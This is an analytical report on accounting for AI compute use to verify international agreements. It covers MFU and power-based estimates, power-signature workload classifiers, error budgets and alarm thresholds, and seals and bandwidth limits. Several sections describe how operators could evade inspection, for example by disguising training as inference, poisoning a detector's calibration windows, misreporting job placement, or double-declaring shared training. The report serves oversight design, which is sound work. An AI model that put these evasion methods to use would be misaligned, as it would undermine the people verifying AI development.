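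The EU's total does not cover all the accelerator-hours that a site's meters record. It includes the computing that developers use to generate private training data, even data they later discard. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models, and the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. An account of computing use would need separate entries for these.

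Cloud companies could apply the hardware formula to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which they would do this using billing records, usage figures and logs of which chips each customer had. Because a customer could split a large job among several providers, the providers would probably also have to share information. None of this is an independent measurement. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no technical way to check them.

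### Estimates from outside the company

Outsiders usually know neither the size of a model nor how much data went into it, so they estimate the computing used to train it from clues such as a company's stock of chips and the prices it charges. AI companies normally keep the actual figures secret, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) made it possible to compare such estimates with a developer's own figures. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that disclosure put the company at some competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*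 (2026).

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. Willison (2025) quoted a writer who reported hearing from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of Kaplan's figures on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, replied with a possible explanation for the error and revised an earlier guess that had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now suspected that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones, that utilisation was about 40% instead of 60% to 70%, and that the models had learned from less data for their size. Nesov also pointed out that "most" models does not mean all, so the largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶.

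Number format and utilisation can change an estimate greatly even when the hours are certain. An H100's peak rate falls by half, to about 989 trillion operations per second, when it works with 16-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones. Ten million H100-hours would yield 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in eight-bit format at 60% utilisation, but only 1.4 × 10²⁵ in 16-bit format at 40%. The EU counts operations in both formats equally, so an estimator has to know which one the developer used.

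An inspectorate should be especially wary of estimates that are too high, because they attribute accelerator-hours to a run that didn't use them. For chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second at 50% utilisation, estimating 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that took 10²⁶ would attribute about 111 million accelerator-hours too many to that run.

### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three methods of compute accounting, each of which compares a site's total computing with the part that declared work explains. In the first, inspectors count the active accelerator-hours, confirm how many operations the declared work required, and calculate how many hours an efficient operator would have needed:

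Hours explained = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ per second, and the inspectors assume an MFU of 50%:

Hours explained = 3 × 10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.5) ≈ 16.7 million

If the operator achieved only 40%, the run took 20.8 million accelerator-hours, and 4.2 million of those (20%) would look unexplained even if the operator was honest.

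The inspectors could assume 40% utilisation instead. But if the operator actually achieved 50%, the declared run needed only 16.7 million hours, and the inspectors would attribute 20.8 million to it. The operator could use the other 4.2 million for undeclared work, and the account would still balance. At 50% utilisation, those hours would yield 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter as many as the declared run.

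| MFU achieved | Hours used (millions) | Unexplained if inspectors assume 50% (millions) | Unexplained if inspectors assume 40% (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.8 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 20.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 0 | −4.2 |

A negative figure is the number of hours the operator could use secretly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming a high MFU, which protects against cheating but can cause false alarms about honest operators whose software is slow. To reduce these false alarms, the inspectorate could assume the best MFU achievable in practice instead of an extreme figure, and help the operator reach it. Some governments would object to giving a rival technical help, but the operator could pay for it out of its savings. The benefit would also be limited, because developers already commonly achieve about 50% in training and nobody can exceed 100%.

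Inspectors can estimate the best achievable MFU from similar runs on similar chips, or from a theoretical model of the run, but the error may still be large. They also need to know the chip's true peak rate. A manufacturer in the same country might understate it to help the operator, so inspectors may have to compare the chip with a known one or examine its layers under a microscope. If the real peak in the example were 10% higher than the recorded one, the operator could hide about 1.5 million hours even if the inspectors' MFU estimate were exactly right.

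The method suits large training runs better than inference. A company may run its chips at low utilisation so that users get quick answers, and demand may fall at night. If inspectors assumed 20% utilisation and the service achieved 10%, half of its accelerator-hours would look unexplained.

### Inferring operations from power

In the second method, inspectors use power readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed:

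Hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the power that the chips draw at time t, in watts, and e(t) is their energy efficiency at that moment, in operations per joule. The integral adds up the results over the whole period. If the efficiency never changed, it would simply be the total energy multiplied by the efficiency. The inspectors then calculate how many of these operations the declared work explains:

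Hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU / MFU)

The same run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations took 20.8 million accelerator-hours at an MFU of 40%. If each chip drew 700 watts on average, the chips used about 5.25 × 10¹³ joules in total. If tests on similar chips gave an efficiency of 7.6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the inspectors would conclude that the site had performed about 4 × 10²⁵ hardware operations.

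That is 10²⁵ more than the operator declared. If the operator recomputed every forward pass, the ratio of HFU to MFU is 1.33, which explains the difference. But an operator that had recomputed nothing could claim the same ratio and use the extra 10²⁵ operations for something else. The most cautious rule would assume a ratio of 1 and forbid recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient. The method is easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

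The efficiency figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because it depends on much more than the model of chip. Chips use energy to move data as well as to do arithmetic, and larger number formats take more energy per operation. When an operator raises a chip's clock speed, the chip's rate of operations rises in proportion, but its power use rises faster. Heat also matters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a report by Meta that the speed of one of its training runs varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. If the chips in the example were 10% more efficient than the inspectors thought, the site would have done 4 × 10²⁴ more operations than the inspectors calculated from the power readings.

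From the power a chip drew, inspectors may be able to work out only how many operations it could have done for each kind of job, for instance one number if it was training and another if it was serving users. An operator could exploit this by misreporting which job each server did. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run B on the first server and A on the second, doing 200 units on each, but declare A on the first and B on the second, at 100 units each. Both declarations would be consistent with the readings, and half of the computing would be hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors should accept only a roughly efficient division of jobs among the servers, which an honest operator would want anyway.

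According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), how tightly a power trace can bound the amount of hidden computing is still an open question. The paper derives an upper limit from the ranges that a few physical quantities can take. An inspectorate needs an upper limit because a best guess may be well below the most computing an operator could have done.

A counter inside the chip would remove the need to infer operations from energy use. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's low-level software. A more secure design would put thousands of small circuits on the chip, each deducting operations from a licensed allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites estimates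 of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even a perfect counter would record all hardware operations, including recomputation, which inspectors would still have to work out separately.

### Work that happens twice or appears twice

Both methods credit the operator for declared operations, so they can fail when two declarations include the same work. Suppose a developer spends 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations on a model, then trains two versions of it with another 3 × 10²⁴ operations each. Each version's total is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including the shared training. If the developer declares both totals, they add up to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would account for 33.3 million accelerator-hours at 50% utilisation. The chips actually performed 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which took 18.3 million hours, so the developer could use the other 15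 million hours in secret.

Recalculating parts of each run would not by itself expose training that was declared twice, since both declarations describe genuine training. Inspectors would have to compare the declarations and count the shared part once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore leaves duplicates to the check on declared work rather than the meters.

Repeated work can also make an honest operator look guilty. If a server fails during training, the developer returns to the last saved copy and repeats the lost work. The meters record the extra hours, but the number of operations required for the finished model doesn't change. If the operator in the main example had to repeat 5% of its run, it would use about another million accelerator-hours, and it could explain them only with a record of the failures.

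### Matching power signatures to declared work

The third method avoids estimating operations. Inspectors find out what pattern of power use a declared job should produce, called its signature, and count the hours in which the meters record that pattern:

Hours explained = hours in which the signature matches verified, declared work

Inspectors could learn the signature by running the job on similar chips of their own, or the operator could estimate it with a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted in 2024 that classifying work from power use would be hard if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors, but suggested it might be feasible if they had temporary access to the operator's code. Experiments in 2026 have made such classification look more practical, at least for single chips.

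Until then, the evidence came mostly from operators who were not trying to hide anything. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test in 2026, using readings from the chips' own sensors. They identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but detected only 43% of it when the operator used the most effective disguise. The operator's software also handles those readings, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones.

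Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external sensor instead. They clamped a coil round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's parameters. The update moves more data than it does arithmetic, so it causes a brief drop in power that has no equivalent in inference.

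Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise changed only a small set of added parameters and scattered short training steps among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of this training, depending on the model, and an extra test for the dip in power raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so anyone using them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours to process the same data.

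Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to the third method with a detector that learned only from the declared work, which was inference and idling on one H200, and flagged anything else. Across 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among the inference on the test day, the detector found them all, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

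The detector's accuracy depended on the recordings it learned from. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so the inspectors would have noticed the mistake. An operator could do more harm by secretly training while the inspectors made their recordings. Kimpson had set the detector's threshold to flag 5% of a set of 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to that set raised the threshold so far that the detector missed all of one type of hidden training, with no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

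These results come from one type of chip, and Kimpson used a very small model of 168 million parameters. The declared work also included no training. At a site allowed to train one model, a forbidden run might produce much the same signature as the permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the related possibility that an operator could compress a declared job into fewer hours without changing its signature. The coils used in both experiments record only changes in current, so inspectors would need a different instrument to measure total energy for the second method.

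A single power meter for the whole site would be a poor substitute for a sensor on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognising training from five-minute power traces. All three classified five kinds of non-training load, including inference requests arriving in a regular rhythm, as training in at least 97% of cases. A decoy could also make a sensor on the chip indicate training, by running the optimiser update and discarding the result. Network traffic could provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which would help to catch a secret model leaving the site but would not directly prevent the secret training.

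False alarms would also be a much larger burden at a full-sized site. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but Kimpson has since measured one for a single chip. If every chip at a 10,000-chip site produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, far too many to investigate one by one.

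## Closing the account of computing use and setting an alarm level

An inspectorate that cannot investigate every suspicious five-second window can close the account over a week or a month instead. It compares the accelerator-hours a site could have delivered with the hours the operator has explained, checks whether the gap would be enough for a forbidden training run, and investigates if it exceeds an alarm level. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, an error of only 1% in the account could conceal more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

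### The balance for one period

The hours in any period fall into three groups:

Accelerator-hours available = idle hours + verified declared use + unexplained hours

A declared job counts towards the second group only once inspectors have confirmed it, for instance by recalculating part of it. Inspectors must also check idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example of what an AI company might publish, 7% of the company's computing is idle because of downtime, spare machines for replacing failed ones, and new racks that have not started work. At a site with 100,000 chips, 7% of a 30-day month is about 5 million accelerator-hours, so inspectors should take the idle figure from power meters instead of relying on the operator's word.

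Interest in such accounts goes beyond treaties. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI research, short of switching the chips off, depends on such an account, because without one a company could do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors effectively. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their computing, and describes a plan to have outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

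Accelerator-hours can't be stored, so the balance has no opening or closing stock. Inspectors therefore need only two of the four measurements in a material balance, but they lose a useful correction. At a reprocessing plant, an error in the closing inventory cancels out in the next balance, but if inspectors credit too many hours to a job in March, April's balance won't correct it. The nearest thing to stock is a training run still in progress at the end of the month. To divide the run between the two months, inspectors would need a copy of the model saved around the cutoff. Without one, the operator could claim some of the work twice.

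The chip ledger determines the left side of the equation, so it has to record the number of chips and how long each was on site. If 1,600 chips arrive halfway through a 30-day month, they add 576,000 accelerator-hours, half of what they would add in a full month.

Any error in the ledger carries over into the account of use. The account can help to expose listed chips that are missing, but not chips that the ledger omits. Suppose the operator has secretly sold 1,000 chips that the ledger still lists. The balance then includes 720,000 accelerator-hours a month that no chip delivered, and the operator has to pass them off as idle time or invent work to fill them. If the ledger instead omits 1,000 chips that are running at the site, their 720,000 hours a month appear nowhere in the balance, and the unexplained figure stays the same whatever those chips do.

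### What a 1% error could hide

A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips has 72 million accelerator-hours available in 30 days. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it, which gives 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per accelerator-hour. The standard error of the unexplained hours is 1% of the hours available, or 0.72 million.

With the same 5% chance of a false alarm and 95% chance of detection as in the Rokkasho example:

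Alarm level = 1.645 × 0.72 million ≈ 1.2 million accelerator-hours

Diversion detected 95% of the time = 3.29 × 0.72 million ≈ 2.4 million accelerator-hours

Those 2.4 million hours would yield about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An operator could reach that total by using the whole site for a day, or about 3,300 of its chips for the month.

An error of 1% is optimistic. Sampling the power meters can give the number of active hours to within a fraction of 1%, but matching those hours to declared work is much less precise, especially if inspectors have to assume a utilisation figure. Dean and Larsen's target for a well-audited company is about 6%. If that means up to 6% of the computing could go to something other than what the company reports, it would come to 4.3 million accelerator-hours a month at this site.

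Inspectors have to choose the false-alarm probability with the number of balances in mind. An inspectorate that closed a monthly account at 50 such sites would run 600 tests a year, and at 5% it could expect 30 false alarms even if every operator was honest. Lowering the probability to 1% would cut that to six. But a diversion would then have to reach about 2.9 million accelerator-hours, instead of 2.4 million, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

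### Random and systematic error over a year

A patient cheater would spread a forbidden run over many months. How much computing they could hide in the account depends on whether the monthly errors are independent or always in the same direction. The table gives totals for twelve 30-day months at the example site.

| Error in each monthly balance | Standard error for the year (million accelerator-hours) | Diversion detected 95% of the time (million accelerator-hours) | Operations |
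|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, independent from month to month | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1%, the same every month | 8.6 | 28 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5%, the same every month | 43 | 142 | about 2 × 10²⁶ |

Errors from sampling the meters are mostly random. An error in a chip's recorded peak rate is systematic, and so is a wrong assumption about how efficiently a company's software runs, at least until the company changes the software. In practice both kinds occur together, and the systematic part soon becomes the larger. If the 1% consisted of a random error of 0.8% and a systematic one of 0.6%, the yearly figure would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the figure for a purely random error.

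All three figures exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, uses 10²⁶, and that much computing could go undetected in a year only in the account with a 5% systematic error. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

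Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which makes the last row of the table more worrying. An account with a 5% systematic error could miss enough computing in a year to train two models at that limit, and many of the Claude models used considerably less. However, chips would probably do less useful work in hidden hours than in declared ones. In the experiments with disguised training on a single chip, the disguises slowed the work by 28% to 69%. A similar loss would reduce the 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the second row to between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁵.

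Systematic error also matters when a state spreads a run over many sites. Suppose 50 sites like the one in the example each divert 1% of their hours. The state gains 36 million accelerator-hours a month, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, yet the diversion at each site is no larger than one standard error. If the errors at the sites are independent, inspectors can detect the diversion by adding the accounts together. The standard error of the total is then 0.72 million × √50, or about 5.1 million hours, so a gap of 36 million is unmistakable. But if inspectors have used the same wrong utilisation figure at every site, the standard error of the total is also 36 million, and adding the accounts does not help. It would therefore make sense to use different methods at different sites, even if one method looked slightly better.

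### Closing the account more often

At Rokkasho, near-real-time accountancy makes a sudden theft easier to detect. An earlier design study shows how strongly detection depends on the length of the balance period. In *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants*, Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981) calculated the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, designed to process 1,500 tonnes of fuel a year. They assumed a 5% chance of a false alarm and inspectors who could verify the operator's measurements.

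| Balance period | Process area | Store with room for 9.9 tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% | 26% |
| 30 days | 82% | 24% |
| 180 days | 25% | 17% |
| 360 days | 20% | 13% |

Frequent balances helped greatly in the process area but hardly at all in the store, because inspectors had to measure the store's very large stock each time, even when little had moved. When Hakkila and colleagues assumed a store of about 1 tonne instead, the chance of detection with a seven-day balance rose from 26% to 99%.

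A data centre has no stock of accelerator-hours, so this limit does not apply. If a daily balance also has a 1% error, a diversion in one day has to reach only about 79,000 accelerator-hours for a 95% chance of detection, which is equivalent to using the whole site for 47 minutes instead of a day. (Thirty tests a month would also produce more false alarms than one, so the inspectorate would have to set the daily alarm level somewhat higher.)

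Detection speed matters because a training run can be short. At the example site, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes less than three days and one of 10²⁶ takes 29 days. Inspectors could easily detect the larger run from a monthly balance, since nearly all of the month's hours would be unexplained. But by then the operator would have a finished model and could have copied it elsewhere. A weekly balance would let inspectors intervene when the model was less than a third trained.

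Dean and Larsen suggest reporting every two weeks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, making most checks several times faster multiplies the money and effort required by roughly the same factor. Extra speed also helps little past a certain point. If governments need days to discuss a suspicious result, getting it a few hours sooner makes almost no difference.

Closing the balance often helps much less against slow diversion. An operator who always keeps 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on secret work diverts 1% of the hours, which is one standard error whether the balance is closed daily, weekly or monthly. Over 12 months of 30 days, this comes to 8.6 million accelerator-hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Hakkila and colleagues also concluded that detecting slow diversion of plutonium in time remained a problem, because of irreducible measurement errors and the large amounts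 passing through the plant.

A running total suits this task. *Safeguarding a reprocessing plant with the method of cumulated flux* describes a method that engineers developed at the French plant UP2. Inspectors keep a cumulative record of everything that enters and leaves the process area. This gives them a daily figure for the material the operator claims is inside, which they compare with the amount expected from the plant's design. In a data centre, the corresponding figure is the running total of unexplained hours, which should stay near zero. A steady rise would indicate either a diversion or a systematic error in the account, but inspectors could not tell which from the total alone.

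### Better algorithms shrink the amount that matters

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends on physics, the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls every year because developers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same results with fewer operations.

Assume that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and that better algorithms cut this to a third each year. After one year, the same model would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than the operator of the example site could hide over 12 months with a 1% systematic error. After two years it would take 1.1 × 10²⁵, about as much as the operator could hide with independent errors. After four years it would take 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the operator could do that much in a single month with about a two-in-three chance of going undetected. To keep pace, the inspectorate would have to cut its error to a third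 every year, from 1% to 0.33% and then 0.11%.

backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing, and cited Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development. By backslashN's account, Plan A would make advances in algorithms public on the grounds that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than its designers thought, smaller clusters outside the system become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

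Nesov, the outside estimator, replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. This is a fair objection to the claim that monitoring has already failed, but the problem is only postponed, because another threefold improvement would lower that figure again.

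The gains may also be smaller for a small, secret project than for a leading company, because many new algorithms help more as the scale of training grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A technique that gives a company a threefold gain on its largest run could therefore give a smaller gain on a hidden run a tenth of the size. An inspectorate that lowered its threshold in line with the best published results would err on the side of caution.

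Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, as Anthropic recommends, but a lower threshold is harder to enforce using an account with a fixed percentage error. They could also limit something other than computing. Kaplan's article was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. More efficient training would not by itself make such a limit outdated. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss would need to be combined with other limits.

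### Alarms from honest operators

The 5% false-alarm probability covers only measurement error. Large data centres also have ordinary problems that use up hours without producing finished work, and these would cause more alarms unless the account allowed for them.

Suppose 60,000 of the site's chips are working on one training run, the software saves the model every three hours, and faults stop the run ten times in a month. Each fault destroys an average of an hour and a half of work, and restarting takes perhaps half an hour more. Ten faults therefore use up 10 × 2 × 60,000 = 1.2 million accelerator-hours, which is enough to reach the alarm level even with no measurement error.

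Utilisation below the level inspectors assume can cause a larger discrepancy. If the site uses 64.8 million accelerator-hours on declared work at 40% utilisation, but the inspectors assume 42%, they will credit the operator with only 61.7 million. The missing 3.1 million hours are more than two and a half times the alarm level, yet an engineer could easily blame the two-percentage-point difference on a slow network.

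Moving the hours into a verified group is better than estimating an operator's usual gap and subtracting it. As with the plutonium balances at Rokkasho, subtracting the gap would also hide any diversion that had been going on from the start. To have the hours verified, the operator would log each fault when it happened and keep the saved copies of the model from before and after it. Inspectors could then compare the log with the power meters, because when 60,000 chips stop training at the same moment, power drops by an amount that is hard to miss and difficult to fake afterwards.

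The inspectorate also needs to know how often such things happen before it relies on the alarm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft on how rival states might check each other's data centres, recommends testing a system to find its typical false positives and their causes. For an account of use, that could mean closing several months of balances at a site where inspectors already know what every chip did. Without such figures, inspectors would have the same trouble judging a gap as the IAEA had at Tokai.

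### Resolving an alarm

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. If the example site's unexplained hours for April came to 1.9 million, against an alarm level of 1.2 million, these responses would apply roughly as follows.

**Preserving the evidence** has to come before the other steps on the list, because inspectors cannot remeasure April's hours in May. The operator must keep the logs, saved models and data at least until the account closes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies might store sensitive data for only a few days to protect confidentiality. That could work if the account is balanced every few days, but if it is balanced monthly, most of the evidence would be gone before the alarm.

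The inspectors ask the operator to explain the discrepancy. The operator might produce a log of ten faults that accounts for 1.2 million hours. If the power readings agree with the log, 0.7 million hours remain unexplained. That is below the alarm level, so the inspectors can close the case while keeping the remainder in the running total. Past studies of arms control recommend that a permanent commission of experts from both sides handle such exchanges, so that a technical question does not have to begin as a diplomatic accusation.

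Inspectors could investigate the site more closely by recalculating a larger random sample of the declared work and interviewing more staff. They could also recount the chips, since an error in the ledger would distort the whole balance. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant repeat its physical inventory. Repeating it is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

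To protect secrets, a routine test might report only whether the work complied. If the inspector asks to see more, the two sides could agree to release a few kilobytes of detail, or to let more people examine the operator's declarations and eventually the code itself. Even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the users' data, so an innocent operator has good reason to resist.

In an extreme case, the inspectorate could demand that the operator switch off the chips at some or all of its sites. This would stop any forbidden run on the declared chips, but shutting down the example site for three days would waste 7.2 million accelerator-hours, worth about $14 million at $2 an hour.

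These steps work best when they end in a clear answer. The low-trust draft warns that inspectors cannot tell from a technical mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The prospect of detection will deter cheats less if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. The draft therefore recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. It does not specify the procedure, because what an investigation should involve is partly a political question.

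An agreement can still rule out some excuses. In the draft's proposed system, equipment at the data centre gives the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of all the data that passes through, and the operator must later produce the matching data on request. Failure to produce it counts as failing the check outright. If inspectors repeat a calculation and get a different result, this leads only to an investigation, because the cause could be technical.

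Inspectors can also count the alarms over a year. Suppose the operator of the example site diverts 1 million accelerator-hours every month, just under the alarm level. If the monthly errors are independent, each balance has about a 40% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 5% for an honest site. The operator might explain away any one alarm, but there would be about five in a year. The chance of four or more alarms in a year is about 77% for this site and about 0.2% for an honest one. By the end of the year, the operator would have gained 12 million accelerator-hours, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

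*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter an operator from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. Imposing them automatically after four alarms would be risky, however, because an honest operator whose software ran slightly less efficiently than the inspectors assumed could set off an alarm every month. Before penalizing anyone, the inspectors would have to look for a systematic error in their own account.

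## Replacing measurement with counting through seals and workload records

An inspectorate can also reduce error by measuring less. It can keep some chips switched off under seal and restrict others so that they can serve users but not train large models. It can have operators keep a separate record of each job, which inspectors can check much as they check numbered fuel assemblies. These records can show that declared work is genuine but cannot reveal a job that was never recorded, so inspectors still need either an account of total use or control over every path by which data could enter or leave.

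### The reactor core under seal

A seal on a reactor core lets inspectors rely on their last check until the operator next opens the core, which happens every year or two for most water-cooled reactors. They can then compare the accounts with the loading pattern, which shows where each assembly sits. In a booklet from the 1980s, the IAEA lists the shields that cover reactors among the places where it uses seals. GE Vernova, a reactor manufacturer, says seals or surveillance usually protect openings such as vessel lids.

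Relying on seals saves a great deal of work. The standard safeguards agreement limits routine inspection of a reactor or a sealed store to 50 person-days a year, according to the IAEA's booklet. For other plants that handle plutonium, the limit is at least 450 person-days and rises with the size of the plant:

Maximum person-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. At Rokkasho's planned 6,600 kg of plutonium a year, the limit would be about 2,400 person-days, nearly 50 times as many as for a sealed store. (These are ceilings. In 1982 the effort agreed with states came to about a quarter of the total they allowed.)

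The method works best when someone opens the core fairly often. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project outline from the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, addresses how inspectors would cope with reactors that run for ten years on one load of fuel. Inspectors would have to rely on the same chain of seals and camera records for a decade before they could check the fuel itself.

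### Chips that are switched off and watched

The closest equivalent for chips is to switch them off. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires this wherever inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how chips are being used. Inspectors on site, or another approved method, must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. For example, inspectors could disconnect a row of racks, seal the circuit breaker and point a camera at the breaker.

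No one has to estimate utilisation for a chip that is switched off. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example switches off 60,000 chips. The other 40,000 have 28.8 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month, and a 1% error is 0.29 million hours. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of about 0.95 million hours, compared with 2.4 million with all the chips running. But the operator would lose 43.2 million accelerator-hours a month, worth about $86 million at $2 an hour, so this is a last resort for chips that have useful work to do.

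A broken seal is also harder to deal with on a rack than on a drum of uranium powder. If inspectors find a broken seal on 1,000 chips a month after their last visit, they cannot tell from a recount whether the chips were running in the meantime. Without a camera or a meter, they would have to treat up to 720,000 accelerator-hours as unexplained. The IAEA uses two containment or surveillance measures where re-verification would be difficult, and this practice makes sense for idle chips too.

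### Slow links between chips

Operators could keep more of their chips working if inspectors could rule out large-scale training in another way. The draft treaty would allow limits on the bandwidth between chips, or how much data they can exchange per second. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth than inference, so chips connected only by slow links can answer users' questions but cannot practically train a large model.

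In a common form of training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, the groups exchange their calculated changes to the model's parameters. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, these changes total 200 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second link would need about 27 minutes to send them, so a run of 100,000 steps would take five years. A group serving users instead, at 10,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token, would use only about 0.03% of the link's capacity.

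Inspectors can check such a limit by examining cables and network switches, without measuring what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a related idea, locking chips into fixed sets that are impractical for training. If a rule covered only AI development, inspectors could leave the work on those chips unchecked and concentrate on other chips.

The limit has to apply between groups of chips, because a large model may need many chips with fast links just to answer a question. Each group could therefore still train a smaller model. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that is strict enough today may be too loose in a few years. Slow links also don't stop people from misusing an existing model. According to the draft treaty's notes, it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing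 one is not doing dangerous work.

### Making each job an item

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues against relying on totals, partly because they reveal little about misuse. Rival governments might agree to deploy only approved models, to forbid uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, or to keep models' written reasoning readable by people. An inspector who knew only how many operations a site had performed, or what share went to training, would learn little about whether the operator was following such rules. For example, an approved model needs about the same amount of computing to write a fraudulent email as an honest one.

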